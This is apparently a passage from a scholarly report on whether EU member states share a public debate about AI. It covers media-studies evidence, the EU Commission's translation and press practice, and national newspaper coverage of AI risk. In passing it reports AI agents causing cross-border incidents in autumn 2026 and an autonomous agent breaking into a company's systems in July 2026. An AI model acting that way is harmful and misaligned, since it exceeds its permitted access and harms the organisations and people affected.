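The usual test comes from Habermas's reply to Grimm, who had argued that Europe lacked the media and parties to support a democracy of its own. Habermas described a European public sphere as one in which citizens could take positions at the same time on the same topics. Klaus Eder and Cathleen Kantner turned this into a rule of thumb in 2000, and van de Steeg and Risse (2010), in *The Emergence of a European Community of Communication*, added a requirement about who takes part. National media then share a debate if they:

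1. cover the same issue,
2. cover it at the same time,
3. use similar frames, so that people in different countries understand the dispute in much the same way, and
4. treat speakers from other countries as legitimate participants, whose arguments deserve an answer.

Newspapers can frame an issue similarly and still disagree about it. A French and a Polish newspaper can take opposite sides on whether a powerful AI model is safe to release and still be part of the same debate. If the French paper discusses only the model's value to French industry and the Polish one only its use by Russian hackers, their readers will be arguing about different questions.

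Van de Steeg and Risse regard similar frames as necessary but not sufficient for a shared debate, because people who debate must also listen to one another. Listening takes a minimal sense of belonging to the same political community, which they think can grow out of the debate itself. They also check whether a newspaper quotes speakers from its own country, because one that quotes only foreigners on a subject is probably treating it as foreign news.

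### 70% overlap and no exchange

A simple measure of how similarly two countries' newspapers frame AI is the overlap in their coverage. Each frame, such as jobs or disinformation, takes up some share of each country's AI coverage. The overlap is the sum, across all frames, of the smaller of the two countries' shares.

| Frame | Country A | Country B | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50% | 20% | 20% |
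| Disinformation | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Suppose countries A and B each published 1,000 articles on AI, and a researcher could pair 700 from A with 700 from B so that both articles in each pair had the same frame. The overlap would be 70% even if every article quoted only politicians and experts from its own country and no argument crossed the border, because the calculation doesn't depend on who is speaking. Two countries could easily have this much overlap without a common debate if their journalists were rewriting the same agency reports about the same American companies.

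The figure would also be 70% if A's newspapers ran their articles in January and B's ran theirs in November. And the overlap depends on how finely the researcher divides the frames. If A's articles on jobs are all about jobs AI will create, and B's are all about jobs it will destroy, splitting "jobs" into two frames reduces the overlap to 50%.

Exchange can also occur without high overlap. B's interior minister might accuse A of ignoring disinformation, and A's newspapers might print the accusation with a reply that unemployment is the greater danger. The two countries would then be arguing about which risk matters more, without either changing its mix of frames.

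*Segmented Europeanization* (Brüggemann, Sifft and colleagues, 2006) describes this difference with two terms from the sociologist Hans-Jörg Trenz. Parallel debates have "connectivability", meaning that people could link them, but they have "connectivity" only when arguments travel between them.

### Who speaks in European newspapers

Koopmans and his colleagues made the largest early attempt to count the speakers. They coded almost 24,000 public claims in 28 newspapers from Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, for 1990, 1995 and 2000 to 2002. A claim was any public demand, proposal, criticism or protest by anyone. For each claim, they recorded the speaker, the target and whether the issue appeared as national, European or something else. The table gives the share of claims by EU-level speakers, such as commissioners, and by speakers in other European countries.

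| Issue | EU-level speakers | Speakers from other European countries |
|---|---|---|
| European integration | 28% | 30% |
| Monetary policy | 22% | 23% |
| Agriculture | 16% | 16% |
| Immigration | 4% | 19% |
| Sending troops abroad | 2% | 19% |
| Pensions | 2% | 6% |
| Education | 0% | 8% |

Newspapers, then, quote the EU on subjects where it has power. Koopmans and Statham drew the same conclusion in their 2010 book, which was based on the project. The 19% for immigration and troops is harder to interpret, because speakers from outside Europe were also common on both subjects, so much of that share may be ordinary foreign news.

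The creation of the euro was almost an experiment in how media coverage changes when power moves to the EU. Between 1990 and 2002, the share of EU-level speakers in coverage of monetary policy rose from 10% to 31%, mainly because of the new European Central Bank, while the share from other European countries fell from 22% to 18%. The European Commission report attributes the fall to national governments and central banks losing powers. For example, a French finance minister's view of interest rates matters less to German readers once the minister has no say in setting rates.

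General-purpose AI models are in a similar position, since only the Commission enforces their providers' duties. If the pattern holds, reporters will quote the Commission more as it uses these powers, but they may have less reason to quote other countries' governments. National authorities will apply most of the rules on recruitment software and exam scoring, so coverage of these subjects may be more like coverage of pensions or education, which quotes few foreign speakers of any kind.

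Britain was the exception in most respects. In its newspapers, 7% of claims came from EU-level speakers and 8% from other European countries, compared with 11% from the United States. Yet more than a third of British claims referred to Europe in some way, so the British were debating Europe mostly with each other.

### Segmented Europeanisation

Brüggemann and colleagues at the University of Bremen studied whether debates had become more European over time. They sampled articles on all political subjects, because searching only for articles about Europe could have exaggerated how European the debates were. They took 3,059 articles from one quality newspaper each in Germany, France, Britain, Austria and Denmark, using two weeks' worth of randomly chosen days from each of 1982, 1989, 1996 and 2003. They kept only articles likely to contain arguments, such as editorials, interviews and analysis.

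EU policy was the main subject of 2% of the articles in 1982 and 9% in 2003. The share that at least mentioned an EU policy rose from 8% to 22%. But the share of quoted speakers from other European countries averaged 17% and showed no upward trend. When Spain, Portugal, Austria and Finland joined the EU, newspapers elsewhere did not discuss them more often. Brüggemann and colleagues called this pattern "segmented Europeanisation", meaning that each country's newspapers covered the EU more, but exchange between countries did not increase.

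Some exchange can still occur when the figure stays at 17%. Half of the quoted speakers were foreign, and the share of guest articles and interviews from other European countries rose from 2% to 9%. The figure also doesn't show whether speakers were responding to one another. A British minister explaining the Falklands war to French readers in 1982 and a Danish economist criticising a French proposal both count as European speakers, but only the economist is debating with the French.

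Van de Steeg and Risse reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying particular controversies, such as the 2000 dispute over Jörg Haider, whose far-right party had entered the Austrian government and prompted the other member states to impose diplomatic sanctions. Van de Steeg and Risse coded 2,160 articles from 15 newspapers in the EU and the United States. On three of the four main dimensions of the coverage, a newspaper's country within the EU explained less than other characteristics, such as its political leaning. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* defended Austria, while Vienna's *Der Standard* gave more space to arguments for the sanctions. American newspapers reported the dispute as a European event and quoted almost no American politicians, although President Clinton had taken a public position.

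Each group criticised the other's evidence. Brüggemann and colleagues called the Haider affair an "easy case", because a dispute over whether the EU may punish a member state is European from the start. Van de Steeg and Risse objected that a few weeks of coverage from one newspaper per country cannot establish a trend. They also conceded that their statistical models explained little of the variation between articles. Evidence from regional newspapers supports Brüggemann and colleagues on coverage of EU institutions. *Europe is already all around*, which covers regional papers in six countries from 1982 to 2008, found a clear rise in the visibility of EU institutions until 2003. References to other member states increased only slightly, though from a fairly high level.

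The two groups also measured different things. On an ordinary day, European newspapers exchange few arguments, a pattern that had changed little in 20 years. In a major conflict over the EU itself, they can develop something close to a common debate within weeks. Quiet coverage of AI in most months therefore does not rule out a shared debate when a serious dispute begins.

### Counting by computer

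Most of these figures are more than 20 years old and come from people reading newspapers one by one. Software can now compare far more articles, in many languages. *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* (2024) describes one method. A language model estimates how similar two articles in different languages are, and a second program groups similar articles into events, of which it found 4,357. Researchers can then measure the diversity of a country's coverage by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the country's articles about each event. Entropy is zero if every article concerns the same event, and greatest if the articles are spread evenly across events. A related measure, synchrony, compares the coverage of different countries.

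Measuring synchrony is a good way to check whether national media cover the same issue at the same time, which used to take months of manual coding. But media in two countries can be perfectly synchronised without quoting each other. *A European Public Sphere United by Football* (Biel, Finger and colleagues, 2025) found strongly aligned coverage in Germany, Norway, Poland and Spain, but the alignment centred on the most prestigious parts of European football and left much of Europe out. AI coverage could converge in the same way on a few American companies and the largest member states. Readers in Tallinn or Sofia would then follow the same subject as everyone else, but no one elsewhere would hear their views.

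Recent evidence also gives little reason to think that coverage of the EU kept rising after 2003. The Banque de France's *Twenty years of press articles on the European Union* (2026) used automated text analysis and found that French coverage of European issues had been limited and stable for two decades, peaking mainly around European elections. The study covers only France, and its method differs from the Bremen group's, so the two results cannot be combined into a single trend.

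### Why the debates stay apart

Language differences explain part of why national debates stay separate, but not all of it. A Greek newspaper can print an argument from Lithuania only after someone has found it, translated it and explained the background. As one might expect, Swiss newspapers, which share languages with Germany, France and Italy, took 30% of their claims from other European countries. But Spanish newspapers, which had no large neighbour in the same language, took 42% of their claims from the EU level or other European countries, about the same combined share as in Switzerland. British journalists quoted Americans rather than Europeans, although they could read a great deal of European material in English.

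National news values also affect which European stories get covered. Koopmans and his colleagues interviewed 110 journalists and editors, and found that newspapers generally choose European stories by the same criteria as any others. An editor in Lisbon will therefore prefer a story that involves a Portuguese minister, victim or company. This preference is reasonable given the paper's Portuguese readers, and need not reflect hostility to Europe.

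A shortage of correspondents in Brussels is probably not another cause. Brüggemann and Kleinen von Königslöw (2007) found that the number of correspondents a newspaper had there had no significant effect on how European its coverage was, while its editorial mission and the size of its country did. An earlier paper from the same project, by Brüggemann and colleagues, reports that Brussels had about 1,000 accredited journalists in 2004, more than the White House or the United Nations, though they had to serve the media of many countries. Extra reporters in Brussels would mostly produce news about Brussels, whereas a Portuguese newspaper needs someone who follows Poland to bring Polish arguments to its readers.

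A country's size can affect the balance between domestic and foreign politicians in its newspapers. In van de Steeg and Risse's sample of articles on the EU's eastern enlargement, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* carried 144 statements by German politicians and 50 by politicians from other member states. The Dutch *NRC Handelsblad* carried 30 by Dutch politicians and 51 by politicians from other member states. A German editor has more people at home whose views affect the outcome than a Dutch editor does.

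The early internet did little to change this. Koopmans's team found that multilingual websites were "excessively rare". Among 1,078 sites of political organisations and media, they found many links within countries and to the EU level, but few between countries. Machine translation has since made foreign pages much easier to read for people who look for them.

News from abroad also faces stricter selection, which favours people in office. Koopmans found that governments and other executives made about a third of the claims that stayed entirely within one country, while civil society groups made 35%. Across the three forms of Europeanised claims, the executives' share rose to 54% and civil society's fell to 13%. Romano Prodi, then the Commission's president, appeared 333 times, two and a half times as often as all European-level civil society groups together. A Spanish newspaper is therefore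 much more likely to carry the German government's view of AI than the view of a German trade union or digital rights group that disagrees.

This weakens the fourth condition even where newspapers quote many foreigners. Readers learn what other governments want but seldom see the arguments those governments face at home, so they may come to think that "the Germans" have one opinion.

### Conflict, crisis and party contest

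Van de Steeg and Risse think a heated quarrel does more to create a European community than any document the heads of government might agree on. In the Haider affair, both sides had to say what they thought the EU was for. Enlargement was a far larger change, but newspapers argued about it less, and mainly about the cost.

The euro crisis that began in 2009 was a harder test because it set countries against one another over money. Kriesi and Grande (2015) found that the crisis made debates in the member states more European. They treat politicisation, in which opposing sides fight over an issue in public, as a separate matter, and their results on it were mixed. German and Spanish newspapers came to frame the crisis in more European terms while relying slightly more on speakers from their own countries.

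A crisis can also push national publics apart. *The Euro-crisis as a catalyst of the Europeanization of public spheres?* examines the idea that a crisis of European integration may help a European public sphere to form by provoking debate in every country. But if German newspapers present Greeks as debtors with no right to complain, and Greek newspapers present Germans as occupiers, the two publics are discussing the same issue at the same time without treating each other as legitimate participants. In the Haider dispute, the camps cut across national borders, which probably helped create a shared debate as much as the dispute's intensity did.

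War can give Europeans a common subject without much dispute. The conflict in Ukraine was a dominant topic of international news from 2014, and *The Ukraine conflict and the European media* (Fengler, Kreutler and colleagues, 2020) compared its coverage in newspapers from 13 countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, many people in western Europe who had known little about Ukraine came to see it as a European country. A common threat can quickly lead people in different countries to see an issue the same way, but people who already agree have less need to hear one another's reasons. A large AI-enabled cyberattack on several member states might have the same effect. AI would be front-page news across Europe, but the argument might begin only when someone proposed a costly response.

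Competition between parties can keep a debate going once the emergency has passed, if parties in different countries divide along similar lines. Swedish and Spanish green parties that both wanted tighter limits on frontier models would have a reason to quote each other, and so would their opponents. But large pro-European parties with internal divisions tend to keep quiet about Europe. Koopmans found that executives spoke about twice as often as parliamentarians and parties in purely national debates, and almost four times as often in Europeanised ones. As Follesdal and Hix would expect, the politicians whose job is to challenge the government were less prominent relative to executives in Europeanised debates, where they are most needed.

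Heavy coverage of the EU can also come from a debate in which only one side is heard. During the 2019 European elections, British and Hungarian media referred to the EU often, but the British public was polarised and the Hungarian press was far from free. The frequent references in these countries are therefore not evidence of healthy debate.

### Are national publics any better?

Someone might object that no country passes the test either. The readers of a tabloid and a financial newspaper in the same city may share few subjects and even fewer frames. Few people conclude that Swiss federal law is illegitimate, even though Swiss news coverage differs between languages. *Triangulating Temporal Dynamics in Multilingual Swiss Online News* (2026) analyses more than 1.7 million Swiss articles published in French, German and Italian from 2019 to 2023. On Brexit, French-language outlets stressed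 France's role in the negotiations, while German- and Italian-language outlets wrote more about the consequences for Europe. Leading newspapers in French- and German-speaking Switzerland also show little openness to each other's speakers and share few frames.

National debates are not very inclusive, either. In Koopmans's data, consumer groups made only 2% of the purely national claims about agriculture, although the period included the mad cow disease scandal. Immigrants made about 4% of the purely national claims about immigration. A standard that requires everyone concerned to take part in the debate is too high for Europe, and it makes the EU look uniquely deficient when national debates share part of the problem.

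The objection holds against that ideal, but not against the comparison with real national debates that Koopmans made. The EU still does worse in that comparison, because civil society's share of claims falls by almost two thirds when debates become European. The Swiss also make up for divided media by voting in the same referendums and by having federal politicians from different language regions deal with one another in the same parliament and government. The EU has a common parliament too, but voters choose it in 27 national contests, mostly on national questions.

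No study supplies a threshold for how much exchange is enough, so this is a matter of judgement. The Swiss case suggests that a fairly modest amount can be enough if other institutions work well. For example, if Polish doctors discover that a widely used AI model gives dangerous advice, and Polish politicians disagree about whether to restrict it, people in Portugal should hear the main arguments on both sides before their government takes a position in Brussels, but they do not have to follow the Polish press themselves.

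## How EU institutions explain AI policy in 24 languages

National newspapers quote the EU most on subjects where it has power, so much of what Europeans read about general-purpose models will start from what the Commission publishes. A reporter in Sofia explaining a new AI rule may begin with a press release, a web page or the rule itself. Some of these texts are available in Bulgarian on the first day, some only months later, and some not at all.

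### What the Commission must translate

Regulation 1 of 1958 sets the official languages of the EU institutions. It now lists 24, and only a unanimous Council can change it. The institutions must publish laws in all 24, which the European Commission's *Why we translate* calls "a democratic safeguard". Anyone may write to an institution in any of these languages and get an answer in the same one. The regulation lets the Commission choose its internal languages, and officials draft mostly in English.

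The guarantee is weaker for texts that are not laws. According to the European Commission's *The Commission's use of languages*, proposals for laws appear in all 24 languages, but staff working documents need not. These include impact assessments, in which the Commission compares its options before choosing one. A Slovene can therefore read a proposed law in Slovene but may need English to follow the full reasoning behind it.

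Decisions addressed to a single company are exempt too. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a frontier model, no rule would entitle the model's users to read the decision in their own language. If regulators should explain their decisions to the people affected, this is probably the most serious gap in the language rules.

The Commission always publishes its press releases in English, French and German, and adds all the other EU languages when the news is important or comes from a meeting of the commissioners. At the daily midday briefing, journalists can usually listen in English or French, but on Wednesdays, when the commissioners meet, interpreters cover 23 languages. The Commission's offices in the member states run their own websites in the local language.

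The Commission aims to offer its main websites in 24 languages but promises only English. Its web policy, as reproduced in the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Language policy*, refers to a "reasonable balance" between respect for languages and limited resources. In practice, the language menu does not reliably show which language a page's text is in. For example, the Commission commits itself to letting everyone "participate in public debate in the 24 EU official languages" on a page whose Hungarian version has its main text in English.

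### From draft to guidance

The proposal for the AI Act and the final law both exist in all 24 languages. The texts that explain to companies what the Act means in practice are less widely translated.

| Text | Languages |
|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal and final law | All 24 |
| Three drafts of the Code of Practice, November 2024 to March 2025 | English; no rule required others |
| Consultation on high-risk AI, June 2025 | English only |
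| Guidelines on general-purpose models | English on 18 July 2025; all 24 by April 2026 |
| The Commission's formal approval of those guidelines | English only |
| Report on who manages risk under the Code, October 2026 | English |
| Announcement of the consultation on fundamental rights assessments, 16 November 2026 | All 24 |

The guarantee never applied to the Code of Practice, which is neither a law nor a proposal for one. *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. A digital rights group in Athens that wanted to change the first draft would have had about a month before the second replaced it. Even a prompt Greek translation would have used up much of that time.

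The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which companies the rules cover. They came out in English on 18 July 2025, and the duties they explain applied from 2 August. Versions in the other languages followed, and by April 2026 the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentioned all 24. The delay probably made little difference to the companies, whose lawyers read English. It matters more for public debate, because journalists are most likely to write about a document in the week it appears.

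### Consultations in English

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has twice dealt with the languages used in consultations. In 2011 the office checked 11 consultations: one had a website in all official languages, three in English, French and German, and seven in English only. In 2012 it concluded that the Commission's restrictive language policy was maladministration. The Ombudsman's *Decision in case 7/2016/PL on the European Commission's language policy* records that the Commission had apparently still not taken adequate steps by the time of a second complaint.

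The Commission changed its rules in April 2017, during that second inquiry. It now translates consultations on the priorities in its annual work programme into all official languages. Other public consultations must appear in at least English, French and German, and in more languages if they are of "broad public interest". They must also have a summary in all 24 languages. People can reply in any official language. The Ombudsman then checked the 61 consultations that opened between May and mid-November 2017. Of these, 29 were available in every language and another 13 seemed to satisfy the new rules in other ways, so 69% complied. Some of the other 19 may have been ready before the rules changed. The Ombudsman also objected that nobody had defined "broad public interest".

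In June 2025 the Commission asked for views on which AI systems should count as high-risk, a question that affects job applicants, pupils and patients. It announced this as a public consultation in *Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*, and a Finnish version of an EU portal carried the notice in English. But the questionnaire, which the Standing Committee of European Doctors reproduced in its reply (CPME (2025)), described a "targeted stakeholder consultation" that was "available in English only". Calling the consultation targeted had practical consequences because the requirement to use at least three languages applies to public consultations.

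English-only forms are reasonable for some purposes. The European AI Office used one for a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, where most participants would be specialists. They are harder to defend for the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, whose questions cover AI imitations of performers, because a Polish actor has as much at stake as an Irish one. The Commission's survey software can handle all 24 languages, since its *General survey about the European citizens' initiative (ECI)*, a form of EU petition, is available in all of them.

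The consultation that opened on 16 November 2026 concerns fundamental rights impact assessments. From December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI must assess how it could affect people's rights before using it. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, is available in all 24 languages and invites comments until 15 January 2027 on the draft questionnaire these organisations will have to complete. To comment usefully, a Slovak patients' association also needs the questionnaire and the explanatory notice in a language its members can read.

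### Commission press releases and readability

A translated text can still be unclear. A text analysis compares all 44,978 press releases that the Commission issued in English between January 1985 and January 2021 with three other kinds of political writing: 92,070 press releases from the British and Irish governments, 2,332 abstracts from political science journals, and about 80,000 paragraphs of political news from British newspapers.

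One measure is the Flesch reading ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, which is plain English. With 25 words and 1.8 syllables it scores about 29, a level for university graduates. The second measure is how common the text's words are in English books. The third is verbs as a share of all verbs and nouns. "The Commission restricted the model" has one verb and two nouns, while "the imposition of restrictions on the model" has three nouns and no verb, and omits who imposed the restrictions.

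The Commission's press releases were less clear than those of the two governments on all three measures. The average British release was about as hard to read as a high-school text, while the average Commission release was at graduate level. Overall, the Commission wrote more like political scientists than like journalists, and used even less familiar words than the political scientists did. Over 35 years, its vocabulary became slightly more ordinary, but its sentences got no easier to read and it used no more verbs.

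Difficult subjects are not the main reason the Commission's releases are less clear than British and Irish ones. The analysis sorted 103,443 releases from all three into 20 topics and compared them on each measure. The Commission was clearer in only four of the 60 comparisons, and by small margins.

The comparison has limits. Unlike most British and Irish civil servants, many Commission officials write English as a second language. A good Polish translation may also be clearer than the English original. The data end before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they show a long-standing habit, but not how readable the Commission's releases about AI are.

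Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. National governments nominate the commissioners, so plain words about a disputed policy can offend people the Commission depends on. Commissioners show a similar caution in their speeches. Tortola (2022), in *Is the European Commission's language becoming more politicised*, finds that their language became less politicised over time across 8,947 speeches by members of the Prodi, Barroso and Juncker Commissions, even though Jean-Claude Juncker had promised a "highly political" Commission in 2014. If Follesdal and Hix are right that voters care about an issue once politicians disagree about it, cautious official language helps keep AI policy off the public agenda.

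### From trust to competitiveness

The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI was subtitled "a European approach to excellence and trust". Economic ambition was thus part of the message from the start, but has since become more prominent. The Commission still describes the aim of the AI Act as "trustworthy AI". By October 2026, its main page on the Act also had a section on "Simplification of the AI Act" and a promise of more uptake, investment and innovation.

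The change is clearest in announcements about particular documents. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) introduced the Code as a tool to "help industry comply". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI stakeholders had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs". Eight days later, she said that the guidelines on general-purpose models would help companies "innovate with confidence" while keeping models safe. In November 2026 the Commission presented the questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment as a way to "simplify compliance", although the assessment exists to protect the people on whom organisations use AI.

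A new audience may explain part of this change. Before the Act passed, the Commission had to persuade legislators and the public that AI needed rules. Afterwards it was mostly writing for companies that had to follow those rules and wanted to hear about compliance. But the policy changed as well as the wording, since the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

Safety became prominent again in autumn 2026, after AI agents caused several incidents. Virkkunen warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In the same month, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI spoke to the AI Board about getting more companies to use the technology. The Commission now both promotes AI and warns about it. The two messages are compatible, but if newspapers each report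 only one, their readers will get very different pictures.

The word "risk" has also had several meanings. In the four-level pyramid the Commission has used since 2021, risk is a legal category for uses of AI, such as sorting CVs, and the pyramid leaves out the dangers of frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) said that reporting incidents would help to "detect risks early", which is closer to the everyday sense of danger. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats risk as a management task, divided into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone who knows only the pyramid could reasonably conclude that the EU's rules are about recruitment software and have nothing to do with loss of control.

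The order in which the European Commission presents its findings also matters. Its *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) gives the first results of its annual digital survey. The headline and opening are about children, so a journalist in a hurry would probably write about them. Worries about using AI come next, then online manipulation, and only then the finding that 80% want AI carefully regulated even if this constrains developers. The Commission does not hide this finding, which it calls "a key message". But it did not simply put the largest figures first, since worries shared by at most 39% of people come before the 80%. The page ends with a link to the Commission's initiatives on child protection, which suggests that it chose the lead to fit current policy.

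### What reporters do with the message

Journalists rely heavily on EU press material, but they don't always keep its emphasis. After the Code came out in July 2025, Innovation News Network's *EU finalises General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ahead of AI Act rollout* quoted Virkkunen's statement at length and called the Code a blueprint for responsible AI. Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* began by reporting that the Code was more than two months late. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* linked the promise of less paperwork to companies' complaints about EU rules and a possible revision of those rules.

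One outlet repeated the official frame, another focused on delay instead, and a third placed it in a political dispute. All three are specialist English-language publications, and three articles are too few to show what is typical. Clearer writing seems to help institutions reach a wider audience. For example, the European Central Bank's press material is more likely to appear in the media the next day if it is easy to read.

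### The case for translating less

The Commission told the Ombudsman that its translators are needed first for laws and key political documents, and that it also has a duty to spend money efficiently. Publishing the three drafts and final version of the Code in all 24 languages would have required 92 translations of long technical documents, 23 for each text, and the 69 translations of drafts would soon have been out of date. Waiting for translations would also have delayed a Code that was already late. Few citizens would have read the translations, and a Greek journalist who reads English can explain a draft to thousands of people who don't.

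That last argument depends on how many people can read English well enough. The campaign group Europokune, summarizing Mendez's *The European Union's approach to multilingualism in its own communication policy* (2022), says 13% to 45% of adults can understand English-only EU texts, presumably depending on how good their English has to be. Slator's *The European Commission Launches a Free Web Translation Plugin* cites Commission research in which 40% reported strong English. That is enough English readers to supply journalists and campaigners in every country. But a consultation in English excludes most Europeans, and probably excludes older and less educated people most often.

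Machine translation weakens the argument from cost. The Commission uses its own service, eTranslation, on websites when no human translation is available. It warns that the result gives only "a basic idea" of the content and that quality varies between languages. That may be enough for a citizen who wants to know what a consultation is about, but not for a hospital that has to comply with a rule. The European Ombudsman similarly uses human translators for most of its own consultations and software for many routine pages, although it has far fewer documents to translate than the Commission.

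The Commission could also choose what to translate based on what is at stake for the public. The case for using all 24 languages is much stronger for a consultation on how much danger from frontier models is acceptable than for one on test methods, even if the former concerns only a few companies and the Commission could call it targeted.

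## How news media in EU countries report AI risk

Newspapers report some of what the Commission publishes about AI and take other stories about AI risk from companies, scientists and news agencies. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of such articles, but nobody appears to have compared coverage across all 27 member states. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, looked for a systematic study of AI coverage from a European perspective and found none. Existing studies cover a few newspapers, one country, articles in English or the whole world. They suggest that newspapers in several EU countries take up AI in the same months and warn of many of the same risks, but they contain almost nothing on whether those newspapers report one another's arguments.

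### The same subject in the same months

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest collection of articles, 293,729 published by mainstream news sites between January 2022 and July 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the report with the European Parliament's Science-Media Hub. The researchers searched headlines and opening lines for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in all 24 official EU languages and several others. They found fewer than 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and by June 2023 the monthly number had grown twelvefold. It peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

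These figures cover news sites worldwide, not just those in the EU. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) provides better evidence on individual EU newspapers. It compares 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers, six of them in Germany, France and Spain and the rest in Britain and the United States. The ten newspapers ran 273 of these headlines in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 in the six months after. The number rose steeply in all five countries at the same time.

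Some newspapers started with much less AI coverage than others. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* slightly more than doubled its output, while the *Münchner Merkur*, a Munich regional newspaper, increased its output almost 38-fold. Germany already had plenty of AI coverage by then. In *A topic analysis of German media coverage of AI*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski analysed 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 alone.

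So these newspapers meet the first two conditions for a shared debate, covering the same issue at the same time, if all coverage of "AI" counts as one issue. A keyword search counts a report on a hospital's new scanner and an essay on the future of humanity as the same issue. *AI in the German Media*, a study of four years of newspaper coverage, distinguishes stories about AI in particular from stories about AI in general, and warns against treating "AI" as a given and stable thing. The keywords can also differ between languages. The Greek terms in the Joint Research Centre's search included plain "artificial intelligence", which may be why one of the main topics for May 2023 is Greece's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

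The EU's own rules were a small part of AI coverage. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list nearly 100 main topics from 18 months in which coverage was heavy or recent. Two are about the EU's AI law: Parliament's negotiating position in June 2023 and the adoption of the AI Act in May 2024. A third is Apple's postponement of its AI system in the EU because of regulatory concerns. Many of the rest concern the products, investments and share prices of American companies. The 18 months do not include December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, or March 2024, when Parliament voted for it. Moravcsik would expect a technical regulation to get little coverage. Follesdal and Hix could answer that Parliament passed the Act by an overwhelming majority, which left journalists little conflict to report.

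National media reported the Act's main stages. In May 2023 the *Diario de Sevilla* in Spain and *Nieuwsblad* in Belgium both covered Parliament's plans for tools like ChatGPT. In December the Romanian site Economedia reported that generative AI was holding up the negotiations. It took the story from Reuters, so Romanians learned of the dispute at the same time as other Europeans and from the same report. News agencies are probably the main reason coverage in different countries coincides.

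### A mostly cheerful tone

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues used a language model to label each headline, translated into English, as positive, neutral or negative. Positive headlines led throughout the period, and fewer than 30% were negative. The model makes mistakes. In tests on translated headlines, 86% of those it called negative really were negative (its precision), and it found 77% of all the negative ones (its recall). If it made errors at the same rate here, the true share of negative headlines would be

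30% × 0.86 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 34%

at most, so the coverage would still be mostly positive or neutral.

More importantly, the 30% counted as negative is not the share of articles about AI risk. Many of the negative headlines were about start-ups that had gone bankrupt or could not find investors, and many of the positive ones were about start-ups that had won money or prizes. An article that welcomes a new law against deepfakes may also count as positive, although its subject is a danger.

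*An Alien in the Newsroom* also finds more positive headlines than negative ones, though the gap narrowed after ChatGPT's launch. It mainly uses an index of "AI anxiety", which measures how far headlines present AI as an independent and mysterious being. The index combines nine features, such as AI as the grammatical subject of the headline, verbs normally used for people, words about the future, and mentions of dangers such as AI escaping human control. After the launch, the index rose by 11% overall, but it fell by 7% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61% in the five regional ones.

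The 61% probably exaggerates the change. Scores rose by 16% at the *Manchester Evening News*, 19% at the *Münchner Merkur*, 50% at the *San Francisco Chronicle* and 59% at *La Voz de Galicia*. The fifth regional newspaper, *Ouest France*, had very few headlines. The group's average could rise by more than any of these because each newspaper's share of the headlines changed. *La Voz de Galicia* had the least anxious headlines of the ten newspapers. It ran 79 before ChatGPT and fewer than twice as many afterwards, while the others went from almost nothing to regular coverage.

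English-language newspapers had the three highest scores over the whole year, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest. This might reflect real differences between countries, but simple wording also raises the score, so a newspaper with a plain headline style will look more anxious than one with a formal style. The index is also out of date, because its makers treated the idea that AI acts on its own as a misconception. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into a company's systems, and an accurate headline about it would have scored as anxious.

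Comparisons of tone between countries are also hard to interpret because some countries' news may be more negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds AI news more negative and cautionary in North America than in other regions, but links this strongly to the greater negativity of North American news overall. The same could be true within Europe. If one country's newspapers are negative about everything, their negative coverage of AI is weak evidence that people there fear AI more than their neighbours do.

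### Which risks newspapers put first

The most direct test of the third condition, similar frames, is *Rethinking the relation between media and their audience* (González Arias and López García, 2024). It covers all 290 texts that mentioned AI in January 2024 in Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Figaro*, Belgium's French-language *Le Soir* and Portugal's *Público*. It identifies 271 statements about risks and sorts them into 14 categories. The table shows four of these categories as a share of each newspaper's risk statements.

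| Risk | *El País* | *Le Figaro* | *Le Soir* | *Público* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25% | 42% | 10% | 16% |
| Use of writers' and artists' work without permission | 11% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| General disorder and uncertainty | 22% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 4% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

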